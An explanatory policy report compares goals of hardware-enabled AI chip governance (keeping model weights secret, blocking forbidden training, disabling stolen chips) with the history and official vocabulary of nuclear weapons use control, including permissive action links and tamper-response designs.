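# Confidentiality and use control in hardware-enabled AI governance

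## What are the three goals, and how do they differ?

Hardware-enabled AI governance means using AI chips to protect AI models and enforce rules about them. Its supporters want chipmakers to add functions that keep a trained model secret, stop forbidden training, or make stolen chips useless. Writers often group these goals under one name, such as "chip security", but a design that achieves one may do nothing for the others. Nuclear weapons policy has long made a similar distinction between protecting secrets and use control, which means measures that allow timely authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use, even by someone who holds the weapon. The best-known example of use control is a coded lock called a permissive action link.

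### Chips, weights, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic that AI models need, which is mostly huge numbers of simultaneous multiplications and additions. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example. Data centers usually buy these chips in servers of eight and connect the servers with fast cables to form clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A few companies design and manufacture nearly all of these high-end chips, including Nvidia, which designs them, and Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures them. This concentration is a large part of why governments see chips as a place to apply rules.

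A trained model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. The developer feeds data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A training run is often spread over many chips, and the largest use more than 100,000 H100s. Inference means using the finished model to answer questions. It doesn't change the weights and needs far less hardware. A model with 400 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H100s.

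Model weights are a file, so anyone who has a copy can run it on suitable hardware, and making another copy costs almost nothing. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects, so one person's possession of a chip keeps it from everyone else.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank known as CNAS, defines hardware-enabled mechanisms as "secure components embedded in AI chips or related hardware" that help carry out policies such as usage restrictions and compliance checks. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the iPhone as a familiar relative, since its hardware keeps unauthorized applications off the phone. The main types proposed for AI chips are these:

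- A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
- Remote attestation produces a signed statement of a chip's identity and software, which a distant party can check.
- Location verification estimates where a chip is, for example by timing its signed replies to servers at known places.
- Compute metering counts the operations that a chip performs.
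- A networking limit caps how many chips can exchange data at full speed, and so how large a useful cluster can grow.
- An operating license is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down.
- Tamper response erases keys or disables parts when a device detects interference.

### Three goals

The goal of confidentiality is to keep secret information, here the model's weights, from any unauthorized party. The adversary may be an outsider who steals a drive, an insider with access to the files, or the lawful owner of the machine, if a developer runs its model on someone else's computers. Confidentiality fails if even one readable copy gets out, and nobody can reverse the leak. A developer who recovers a stolen drive still cannot know how many copies exist, and the loss shrinks only as the model goes out of date.

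Unauthorized training means training a model that a rule, license or agreement forbids. The goal here is to enforce a limit on what computing power may produce, and the typical adversary is the lawful owner of the chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) notes in a footnote that the "adversary" may simply be a company trying to evade regulations. O'Gara and colleagues describe a small commercial example in which customers bought Nvidia's gaming chips in large numbers and connected them for AI training, which breached Nvidia's terms of service but involved no stolen chips or leaked secrets. Whether a failure is reversible depends on timing. A regulator who notices halfway through can halt the run, and the owner's loss is mostly electricity. Once the run is complete, the model's weights are in a file that can be copied as easily as any other.

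Denial of stolen chips means making a stolen or diverted chip useless to whoever holds it. The asset is the hardware's capacity to compute, whatever the work. Three kinds of adversary turn up in recent cases:

- Outside thieves hijacked an $11.4 million shipment of Nvidia chips in California, as Lilly (2026), in *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment*, reported. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, gives an expert estimate of more than $100 million in stolen components between June and late October 2026.
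- A diverting buyer acquires chips lawfully, or appears to, and passes them to a buyer or country that may not have them. In a case that CNAS recounts, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.
- An insider works within the supply chain. In March 2026 US prosecutors had just indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

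Diversion is a much larger problem by volume. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though researchers can only extrapolate from the schemes investigators have found.

Use control aims to prevent the wrong holder from making productive use of the hardware. A failure is easier to recover from than a leak of weights, because it lasts only as long as the use does. Police can seize the machine, or a license can expire. Neither undoes the work already done, and if that work was a training run, the trained model may already have been moved elsewhere.

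Two of the goals, preventing unauthorized training and making stolen chips unusable, are forms of use control. A training rule prohibits one kind of work for everyone who holds the chip, including its rightful owner. A denial mechanism blocks all work, but only for someone who shouldn't have the chip. The third goal, confidentiality, restricts who can know something. It may not apply when chips go missing. For example, new processors stolen on the way to a customer don't contain a model.

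### Verification

Many proposals that sound like use control are verification. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) defines verification for export controls as obtaining information that determines with high confidence whether someone has violated the controls. The information may concern where the chips are, who has them, or what they are doing. Avellar states that such mechanisms detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. For example, a timing check might show that a server has been moved from Malaysia to China, but the server would keep working until someone intervened.

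Verification may still have some value as a deterrent. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Tavenner interviewed, expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. He thinks the added cost could deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling it would prevent. Deterrence also requires an adversary who fears getting caught. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue for automatic enforcement partly because terrorist groups may be indifferent to punishment and powerful states may be able to resist it.

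A single device can serve both verification and use control. A location check that only reports a failure is verification, but it becomes part of a use control if a failure also shuts the chip down. CNAS makes the same distinction in its report on governable chips, where verification lets a user prove a claim about what a chip is doing, and an operating license provides enforcement if the user refuses to do so or is found to have acquired the chip illegally.

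American legislation shows how easily the goals can be conflated. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, declares that exported chips need protection from "diversion, theft, and other unauthorized use or exploitation", but it mainly requires them to carry location verification. It mentions ways to alter the functioning of illicitly acquired chips only as a subject for the Commerce Department to study. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defines its aim more carefully. It calls for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, and it adds that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area). The section also doesn't direct the department to apply the requirements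 to chips inside the United States, where thieves took the $11.4 million shipment. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarizes the possible mechanisms in the House bill as on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers, none of which disables a chip.

The measure was still a proposal in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website, listed the Chip Security Act among the bills going into the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a set of chip bills that committee lawmakers wanted in the year-end defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

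Engineering readiness follows the same pattern as the legislation, with a reporting mechanism closer to deployment than those that would stop a determined holder. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. He rates location checks based on signal timing, which report where a chip is, as near-term. Compute meters and off-switches built into the chip still need research and development, and chip-level networking limits are speculative.

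### A stolen server

Suppose thieves steal a server with eight AI chips from a data center. Its drives hold the weights of a proprietary model that the owner was running for customers. The thieves have tools and plenty of time, but no passwords and no help from the owner or the manufacturer. Unplugging the server to move it erases the chips' working memory, so the weights remain only on the drives.

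How the owner and the manufacturer set up the server determines whether the thieves can read the weights, run the model on the server, train another model on it, or use the chips at all. The table optimistically assumes that every protection works perfectly.

| State of the stolen server | Read the weights? | Run the model on it? | Train another model on it? | Use the chips at all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
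| Weights unencrypted, chips unrestricted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights unencrypted, chips disabled | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weights encrypted with the key elsewhere, chips unrestricted | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weights encrypted, but the chips unlock them internally at start-up | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights unencrypted, chips limited to inference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Disabling the chips does not protect the files on the drives. The thieves can copy the weights and run the model on rented chips. If the weights are encrypted and the thieves cannot get the key, they cannot use the model but still have eight good processors, which is probably all that someone stealing for resale wanted. If the chips decrypt the weights internally, the thieves can use the model by typing in questions and reading the answers, without ever seeing the weights. The only fixed dependency in the table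 is that chips which cannot compute can neither run nor train a model.

A "yes" to training needs a sense of scale. A 2023 US executive order, which a later order revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so eight of them at full speed would need

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

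or about 400 years. One stolen server is no route to a model of that size, although it is enough for small models and for fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model with a little further training. If the weights are readable, the model to adjust may be the stolen one. Forbidden training at the largest scale is a matter of many thousands of chips, and whoever controls that many is more likely to be their lawful owner or a large smuggling customer than a gang with a truck.

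### One mechanism, several goals

O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypted connections between chips and other components in a cluster. They say the technique can verify which chips are working together, limit how many can join if regulations require it, and protect weights and training data from unauthorized access. All three uses are plausible in a working cluster. On the stolen server, however, encrypting traffic between chips does not protect an unencrypted file on a drive, and a cap on cluster size that permits groups of eight does not limit what the thieves can do with the server.

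In CNAS's working paper, offline licensing gives a chip an operating license that it uses up as it computes. The paper lists among its purposes preventing unauthorized use, such as the use of smuggled chips or use that violates international agreements. If a smuggler cannot renew the license, the chip slows down or stops. But a lawful owner with a valid license can spend the same operations on permitted or forbidden training, and the license makes no difference unless its issuer can learn which it was or the chip itself enforces a rule about the work.

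Petrie and colleagues make the broadest claims, for a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would put an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. They list location checks, encryption of weights before they leave the device, limits on training compute, and expiring licenses among its possible uses. These functions share the enclosure, but someone has to choose to turn on each one. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys, which protects whatever those keys had encrypted, but permanently disabling the chip by blowing microscopic fuses is a separate, optional step. Without it, a thief who can't recover the weights may still have a working chip.

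## How did nuclear weapons policy separate use control from secrecy?

A thief who has a working chip but cannot read the weights is in a similar position to an allied pilot in 1960, who could take off in an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons without knowing any of their secrets. The United States had spent fifteen years keeping its bomb designs secret, but that secrecy could not stop someone who already had a finished bomb from using it.

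Early American bombs were largely protected from misuse because they were stored incomplete. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history of safety, security and use control at the laboratory that engineered much of each weapon's non-nuclear hardware, describes the arrangement. The fissile material sat in a removable capsule. Civilians from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then built the country's nuclear weapons, kept the capsules in a separate facility on the same site, so anyone who wanted to misuse a bomb first had to get a capsule from them. Sealed-pit weapons, which entered the stockpile in 1957, ended this arrangement. Their fissile material was enclosed in high explosive at the factory, so whoever held one had a complete weapon.

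### One sentry and a loaded aircraft

In early 1960 the United States began stationing nuclear weapons more widely in Europe, including at allied bases. American law required the United States to keep custody and control of the weapons except during hostilities. That December, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured 15 nuclear installations in eight countries to see how this worked in practice.

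Their scientific adviser was Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos and later directed the laboratory. He had worked with Enrico Fermi on the first nuclear reactor and filmed the Hiroshima mission from an accompanying plane, as Garwin recounts in *Harold M. Agnew* (2015).

The computer scientist Ross Anderson quotes an account of the visit in his textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*. The visitors saw aircraft on runways in Germany and Turkey, ready to take off at the first warning, with fully operational nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, on a whim or on German orders. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

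The committee thought such arrangements amounted to joint possession and considered American custody under them a fiction. In a secret study in early 1961, it listed protecting design information and preventing unauthorized use as separate problems. It proposed at least two American guards with every weapon in transit to protect the design information, and it wanted new ways of arming and disarming the weapons to prevent unauthorized use.

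### A lock that began as a safety device

Agnew already knew of a device that might help, although its inventor had meant it to prevent accidents. Sandia was then fitting warheads with sensors that prevented arming until they detected something distinctive, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. This didn't work for atomic demolition munitions, because soldiers carry them to the target and leave them there, and nothing about that journey is distinctive. For these munitions, Sandia engineer Don Wilkes had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses were a code only in the sense that they were unlikely to occur by chance.

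Two of Wilkes's colleagues had described the switch to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After the European trip, Agnew saw that the switch could also keep a weapon unusable until someone supplied the code. On January 5, 1961, the heads of Los Alamos and Sandia sent the AEC a memo in which Agnew proposed putting a small coded receiver in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon. The receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the right signal.

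Officials then had to work out which problems a lock would solve. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, had argued in March 1961 that a lock would help satisfy the legal requirement of American custody. That July, State Department lawyer John Pender disagreed in a memo now filed as the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). He wrote that custody meant physically guarding a weapon so that nobody else could get to it, whereas control concerned unauthorized use. A lock would provide control because friendly forces couldn't fire the weapon without the code. It wouldn't stop them from seizing the weapon, although Pender thought it would probably remove their main motive for doing so.

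He also noticed that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's existing plans allowed American custodial units to destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands but had no similar provision for seizure by an ally.

### Kennedy's order

By the spring of 1962 President Kennedy had to decide how many weapons to lock. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choice in a memo of May 29, which accompanies the order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four objectives that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

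- stopping a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat
- making sure that weapons would be useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them by force

Existing safeguards met the first objective, at least in part. Wiesner thought the available locks would strengthen that protection and deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. The fourth objective could not be met until someone developed a weapon that destroyed itself when an intruder tried to bypass the lock.

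Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) that Sandia's simple combination lock would delay an intruder by only two to four hours if he knew how to take a warhead apart. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory were designing a more ambitious system, also meant to guard against an ally who seized a weapon, a thief who took a complete one, and a saboteur who wanted to fire or disable one. It would take several years to perfect and could not be fitted to existing weapons. Taylor complained that the scientists were setting their own objectives because nobody had told them what performance the government wanted or who in the chain of command would hold the codes.

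Wiesner offered Kennedy five programs. The narrowest, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The broadest, at about $23 million, covered every American nuclear weapon committed to NATO and dispersed in the European area, whether American or allied forces would deliver it. The AEC expected to finish the narrowest by June 1963 and the broadest by August 1964. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the broadest in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160) and ordered urgent research on better locks. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson's chapter presents it as a response to the crisis.

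### Why the military resisted, and what changed its mind

Commanders worried first about readiness. A weapon that needs a code is useless if the code doesn't arrive, and communications with units in Europe were poor. The Joint Chiefs argued in 1961 that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". Pender thought this assumed what it needed to prove. He proposed that the military say what readiness required, other departments judge the political and legal consequences, and the president settle any disagreement.

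The chiefs also distrusted anything that might let someone bypass the chain of command. Some of the official studies that followed Agnew's proposal recommended no lock, on the grounds that ordinary security measures were enough. The device was originally called the "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive". Some officers still resented the device years later as something civilians had forced on them.

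Wiesner's plan made the lock easier to accept because any level of command could hold the codes, down to the American custodial officer beside the weapon. If necessary, the president could release the codes to the field and restore the earlier state of readiness. But a unit that has both the weapon and its code is hardly more restricted than before.

An argument about dispersal eventually persuaded the military to accept locks. Weapons in a few bunkers are easy to guard, but an enemy can destroy or capture many of them at once. Spreading them out in a crisis makes them harder to hit but leaves each one with fewer guards. With locks, commanders could send the weapons out early and keep the codes at headquarters. Someone could now hold a weapon without being able to fire it, so officers who had seen the lock as a restriction could also see that it allowed them to move their weapons around.

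### Slow adoption

The locks spread much more slowly than Kennedy's timetable suggested. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none during the Cuban crisis in October 1962. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

Nearly the same problem arose again twelve years later. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, writes in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that fighting between two NATO members in 1974 led Defense Secretary James Schlesinger to ask about the American weapons nearby. The two were presumably Greece and Turkey, which clashed over Cyprus that year. Schlesinger learned that many tactical nuclear weapons had no permissive action links, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of them. The Pentagon took two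 more years to finish equipping those weapons with the links.

"Equipped" covered a wide range of devices. Wiesner had recommended mechanical combination locks as a stopgap for bombs that couldn't easily be fitted with electromechanical ones. According to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. Some stayed in service until about 1987.

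The Navy was largely exempt. Its weapons at sea faced little risk of capture and had no foreign custodians, and a submerged submarine might not receive a code. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtained and published Stevens's history, the Navy long preferred a removable component for weapons on ships, which the local commander kept until the decision to fire. On missile submarines, even that would have reduced readiness too much.

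Procedures alone had weaknesses. According to the National Security Archive, a safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the metal shields around the launch circuits and send a missile into powered flight. The Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars, and in the 1990s it added a use control system to its missile submarines.

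The best-known story about these locks concerns the land-based Minuteman missiles. In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on fitting them with permissive action links until it had a feasibility report, according to a catalog entry for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, later said that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlock code at its launch centers to eight zeros because it feared that the real codes would not be available in a war. He said that crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their launch checklist until 1977.

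According to a 2014 report in *Foreign Policy*, the Air Force denied this, telling the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to "enable" a Minuteman missile. Read literally, the denial might cover only the act of unlocking a missile and not Blair's claim about how the code was set, but the Air Force meant it as a rebuttal, and the dispute remains open. If Blair was right, the lock gave almost no protection against the missiles' own crews, since every crew knew the code.

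### The official vocabulary today

The current American definitions are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order known as DOE O 452.4E. The department, which inherited the AEC's weapons work, approved it on August 5, 2026, to replace a version from May 2024. The main terms, in condensed form, are these:

| Term | Official meaning |
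|---|---|
| Security | Protecting classified and other controlled information, nuclear materials, weapons, components, facilities and equipment |
| Use control | Ensuring timely authorized use while preventing or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation |
| Surety | Safety, security and use control together |
| Delay | Impeding an adversary who is trying to reach a protected asset or complete a malevolent act |
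| Deliberate unauthorized use | An unauthorized nuclear detonation, or the theft of a nuclear explosive, resulting from deliberate malevolent acts |
| Denial of authorized use | Any unauthorized act that would prevent a weapon's authorized use or intended functioning |
| Recapture | Regaining control of a weapon or special nuclear material that is in unauthorized hands but still on a department site |
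| Recovery | Regaining control of it after it has left the site or the department's possession |

"Deliberate unauthorized use" includes theft, even if the thief never tries to detonate the weapon, whereas "use control" concerns only detonation. So if thieves steal a complete weapon but can't detonate it, deliberate unauthorized use has occurred even though use control has worked.

Protecting information is a matter of security alone. A spy who photographs a warhead's drawings has defeated security, but the drawings don't make any weapon easier to fire unless they help someone get around its lock. Stolen plutonium is also a matter of security, because it doesn't meet the definition of a nuclear explosive, which is an assembly that also contains high explosive or propellant and can produce a nuclear detonation. By the same logic, the stolen server with readable weights and disabled chips would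 be a failure of security and a success for use control.

Conversely, an insider can defeat use control without getting past a fence or stealing a secret. If a custodian who is allowed near a weapon sets it off without orders, use control has failed completely. A saboteur who cuts a wire so that the weapon won't work denies authorized use, which also defeats use control because the definition requires timely authorized use as well as the prevention of unauthorized detonation. Taylor's saboteur of 1962 could have caused either failure, by firing the weapon or making it inert.

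Stevens defines the same ideas as probabilities. Information security concerns the chance of losing critical design or operational information, and physical security the chance of losing possession of a weapon. Use control concerns the chance that an adversary can produce a nuclear detonation *given* that physical security has already failed. For a stolen weapon the last two combine:

P(theft and detonation) = P(loss of possession) × P(detonation | loss of possession)

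Guards and fences reduce the first factor, and locks reduce the second. On the German runway, the first factor was close to one whenever the pilot chose to leave, so the risk depended almost entirely on the second, and in 1960 nothing reduced it. Stevens doesn't think anyone can put meaningful numbers on use control, because the risk depends on who the adversary is, and in practice analysts work through threat scenarios. The formula is still useful for understanding what each measure does. It doesn't include information security, although a leaked secret could raise either factor.

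The definition of use control includes delaying unauthorized use. A lock that holds for four hours helps only if someone can recover the weapon within that time. The U.S. Department of Energy therefore requires measures to help recapture and recover lost or stolen weapons, and assigns offices to coordinate that work.

### When the goals conflict

Goals that are defined separately can still interfere with each other, so the department requires its staff and contractors to evaluate whether a control that serves one part of surety harms another. They must also document, at the appropriate level of decision, the trade-offs and how they resolved any conflict. The department divides responsibility between the chief of defense nuclear security, who runs the programs for guards, personnel, materials and classified information, and the stockpile management office, which directs assessments of how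 well use control works and oversees how the programs fit together.

Stevens's history describes a trade-off between safety and use control. A safety switch and a use control switch both keep an arming circuit open. Engineers want the safety switch to close as late as possible, after an irrevocable commitment to the target, but they want the use control switch to close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. Sandia kept the hardware for the two functions separate and gave the work to different organizations.

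The B61-5 bomb had both kinds of switch. Some stood on alert in Europe on aging F-4 aircraft, which lacked the equipment to send the safety signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it from the ground when they entered the use control code, but the Air Force chose to bypass the safety switch when it loaded the bomb. As a result, these bombs stood on peacetime alert with one of their two protections against accidental nuclear detonation disabled, though their use control locks were unaffected.

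### Secrets about the locks

Use control and secrecy are different goals, but a lock depends on keeping some things secret, including its code, how it works and how someone might defeat it. In 1961 Stevens helped finish a report by the three weapons laboratories that recommended coded controls and a rule against leaving anyone alone with a weapon. According to the National Security Archive, his own contribution was to notice that the military's manuals and training were so thorough that a malicious insider could learn too much from them about how the weapons worked. He recommended cutting unnecessary detail and giving the manuals to fewer people.

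A separate order now covers this kind of information. Its current edition, DOE O 452.7A, is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026). The department approved it on the same day as the main order, and it replaced a version from May 2020. It deals with two categories of nuclear weapon data:

- Sigma 14 is information about how vulnerable American weapons are to denial of authorized use, or to deliberate unauthorized use that could lead to a detonation.
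- Sigma 15 is information about the design and function of use control systems, features and components, although some design information falls outside the category.

Access to the material requires formal authorization and a need to know the specific information. Holders must keep the material apart from other classified documents, destroy surplus copies as soon as practical, and check a recipient's authorization before sending anything. The rules apply to hardware as well as paper, since someone could learn how a lock works by taking one apart.

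An earlier edition, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2010), explained the department's reasons more fully. It restricted information that could significantly help an adversary obtain an unauthorized detonation or deny authorized use, and it counted "bypass scenarios" as Sigma 14. It treated weaknesses as more sensitive than designs. Staff could send Secret-level Sigma 15 data over certain approved classified networks, but they could send Sigma 14 data only over a network that the department had specifically accredited for it. A site that lost Sigma 14 material had to report the loss within an hour of declaring a security incident.

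Secrecy about the locks can also hinder use control in other countries. The United States had reason to want other nuclear powers to lock their weapons, and in 1971 it offered its technology to the Soviet Union. It helped France through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their designs and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. When China asked for similar help in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, because explaining the locks would have revealed too much about the design of American weapons.

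## How does a nuclear use-control lock resist the person holding the weapon?

American officials keep the workings of permissive action links secret, but they and outside scholars have published the main design principles. In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, Stein and Feaver explain that someone can defeat a lock on a nuclear weapon, like one on a car's ignition, by picking it or bypassing it. Picking means getting the lock to open, usually by finding or guessing the code, while bypassing means making the weapon work with the lock still shut. A longer code makes picking harder but doesn't protect against bypassing.

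According to Stein and Feaver, designers recognized from the start that the main challenge was preventing someone from bypassing the lock. Unlike a bank burglar, who has to finish before morning, someone who has taken a weapon may have days to work on it in a workshop.

### Guessing the code

The first electromechanical locks took a four-digit code, which allows 10,000 possibilities. Someone who could try one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. With six digits, the same search would take about 116 days.

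Limiting the number of wrong tries is much more effective than adding digits. If the lock shuts down after a fixed number of errors, extra time is of no use to the guesser, and the chance of success is simply

P(correct guess) = tries allowed ÷ possible codes

If a six-digit lock allowed five tries, for example, the chance of guessing the code would be one in 200,000. This assumes the code is random and secret, which a code of eight zeros would not be.

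A limit on tries can lock out authorized users, because the lock responds the same way to a thief guessing codes and a frightened officer mistyping one. A saboteur could also deny authorized use by deliberately entering wrong codes until the weapon is disabled. Long codes make honest mistakes more likely. Anderson reports in *Nuclear Command and Control* that the American weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable under battlefield conditions.

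A thief might also steal the code, for example during maintenance. Replacing the power supply in an early lock could expose its code, so the designers could not give every weapon the same code. According to Anderson, American systems now use public-key cryptography, a type of encryption in which a calculation is easy in one direction and impractical in reverse. Headquarters can derive each weapon's code from a master code, but a technician who learns one weapon's code while changing a battery can't use it to work out the master code.

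### Categories A to F

American permissive action links come in lettered categories. The table combines the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) with other published descriptions, which differ on some details. The public lists have no category E.

| Category | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mechanical combination of three to five digits | A basic lock; in later versions two people could each hold part of the combination |
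| A | Four digits | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which the crew opened by plugging in a portable device |
| B | Four digits | Control from an aircraft cockpit, and the ability to relock the weapon or change its code; later models limited wrong tries |
| C | Six digits | A longer code, with limited tries |
| D | Six digits, several codes | Different codes for different purposes, including training and disabling the weapon |
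| F | Twelve digits, several codes | A much longer code |

Category C may have been only a late model of category B, and most published accounts leave it out.

Category D, originally designed for the warhead of the Lance battlefield missile, made the biggest change in how commanders could use the locks by accepting several codes. Anderson connects the need for several codes to a change of strategy in the 1960s and 1970s. Under massive retaliation, the president would release all the weapons or none, but under "measured response" he might want to release only the nuclear artillery in Germany. A weapon that accepts several codes can belong to several such groups, so one transmission can unlock the chosen group. Crews can also practice with a training code, which produces a realistic response without unlocking anything.

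These letters mostly describe the part of the lock that receives the code. They are a poor guide to how well a weapon resists bypassing, because a twelve-digit code gives no more protection than a four-digit one against someone who bypasses the lock without entering a code.

### Making a bypass useless

Designers first tried to make the lock hard to reach. The political scientist Dan Caldwell writes in *Permissive Action Links* (1987) that the early devices were simply attached to a weapon's electrical circuitry, and that designers soon saw how easily a skilled person could bypass them. They then buried the device deep inside the weapon, as Agnew had proposed, so that no one could reach it without taking the weapon apart. They also disguised the switch so that its purpose would be unclear to anyone without the manual.

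Making a lock hard to reach only adds work if that is its sole protection. Maxwell Taylor estimated that bypassing Sandia's early lock would take two to four hours. The weapon must also be big enough to bury the lock inside. Atomic demolition munitions were too small and simple for that, according to Anderson, so the military kept them in special containers that detected tampering.

In 1961 scientists at Livermore gave up on an indestructible lock and began trying to build a weapon that would stop working if anyone interfered with the lock. Stein and Feaver write that the scientists had shown by 1964 that this was possible, and that weapons with category D and F links used the perfected design. Entering too many false codes or trying to bypass the lock would disable such a weapon until the weapons plant reassembled it. Caldwell adds that designers enclosed the lock, or in some cases the whole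 weapon, in a protective skin, and that penetrating the skin would irreparably damage the weapon.

With Livermore's approach, an intruder has to reach the mechanism behind the lock without setting off the response, which would destroy what he came for. A clumsy attempt on an ordinary lock would only delay him.

The designers set themselves a demanding standard. Stein and Feaver describe a belief that someone with a stolen weapon, a set of drawings and the technical capability of a national laboratory still couldn't detonate it without the code. The people who held that belief had seen the classified evidence, but outsiders can't check it. Admiral Gerald Miller had made a more modest claim in 1976, when he told a House subcommittee that the links were a way "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation".

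The standard is harder to meet if the thief has more than one weapon. Anderson writes that planners assume a renegade government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. The survivors might learn something from each failure, so the protection can't depend on surprise.

Anderson describes a control device, carried on airborne command posts, that would blow itself up to protect the secret keys in its memory. In tests, chip fragments a millimeter across survived the explosion. Engineers then rewrote the software to split the keys into two parts stored more than a millimeter apart, so that no fragment of that size would hold both. Competing agencies also attack the weapons' protections to find weaknesses the designers missed.

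Authorized technicians still need to open a weapon for maintenance. They use a separate code to turn off the tamper protection, which gives an adversary another secret to steal. The devices that store the codes therefore have protections similar to those of the weapons.

### Disabling on command and disabling on detection

A lock withholds the ability to detonate the weapon. Other devices remove that ability for everyone, including the rightful owner. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists two such devices alongside the permissive action link.

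The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, describes command disablement as a system that a person activates manually to disable essential components without violence, leaving the warhead inoperable. Depending on the weapon, the system may be internal or external.

An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and damages or destroys them without needing an order. Neither system is on every American weapon.

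Command disablement and active protection cover different situations. Command disablement suits a custodian who sees that an enemy, or an ally, is about to overrun the site. A surprise attack may leave no one able to give the order in time, and a custodian who is working with the thieves won't give it. Active protection still works when every guard is dead or disloyal, but it responds to interference with the weapon, and loading an intact weapon onto a truck may not trigger it.

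A government that cannot disable a nuclear weapon has the cruder option of detonating it. During the generals' revolt against Charles de Gaulle, the French government reportedly ordered a nuclear device in Algeria detonated to keep it out of the military's hands.

Automatic disablement also creates a risk for the owner, since a false alarm could ruin a working weapon. Anderson notes that the ability to change codes in the field was partly a way to recover from false alarms, but a new code can't repair a destroyed component. With command disablement, the custodian can at least check whether a threat is real before giving the order.

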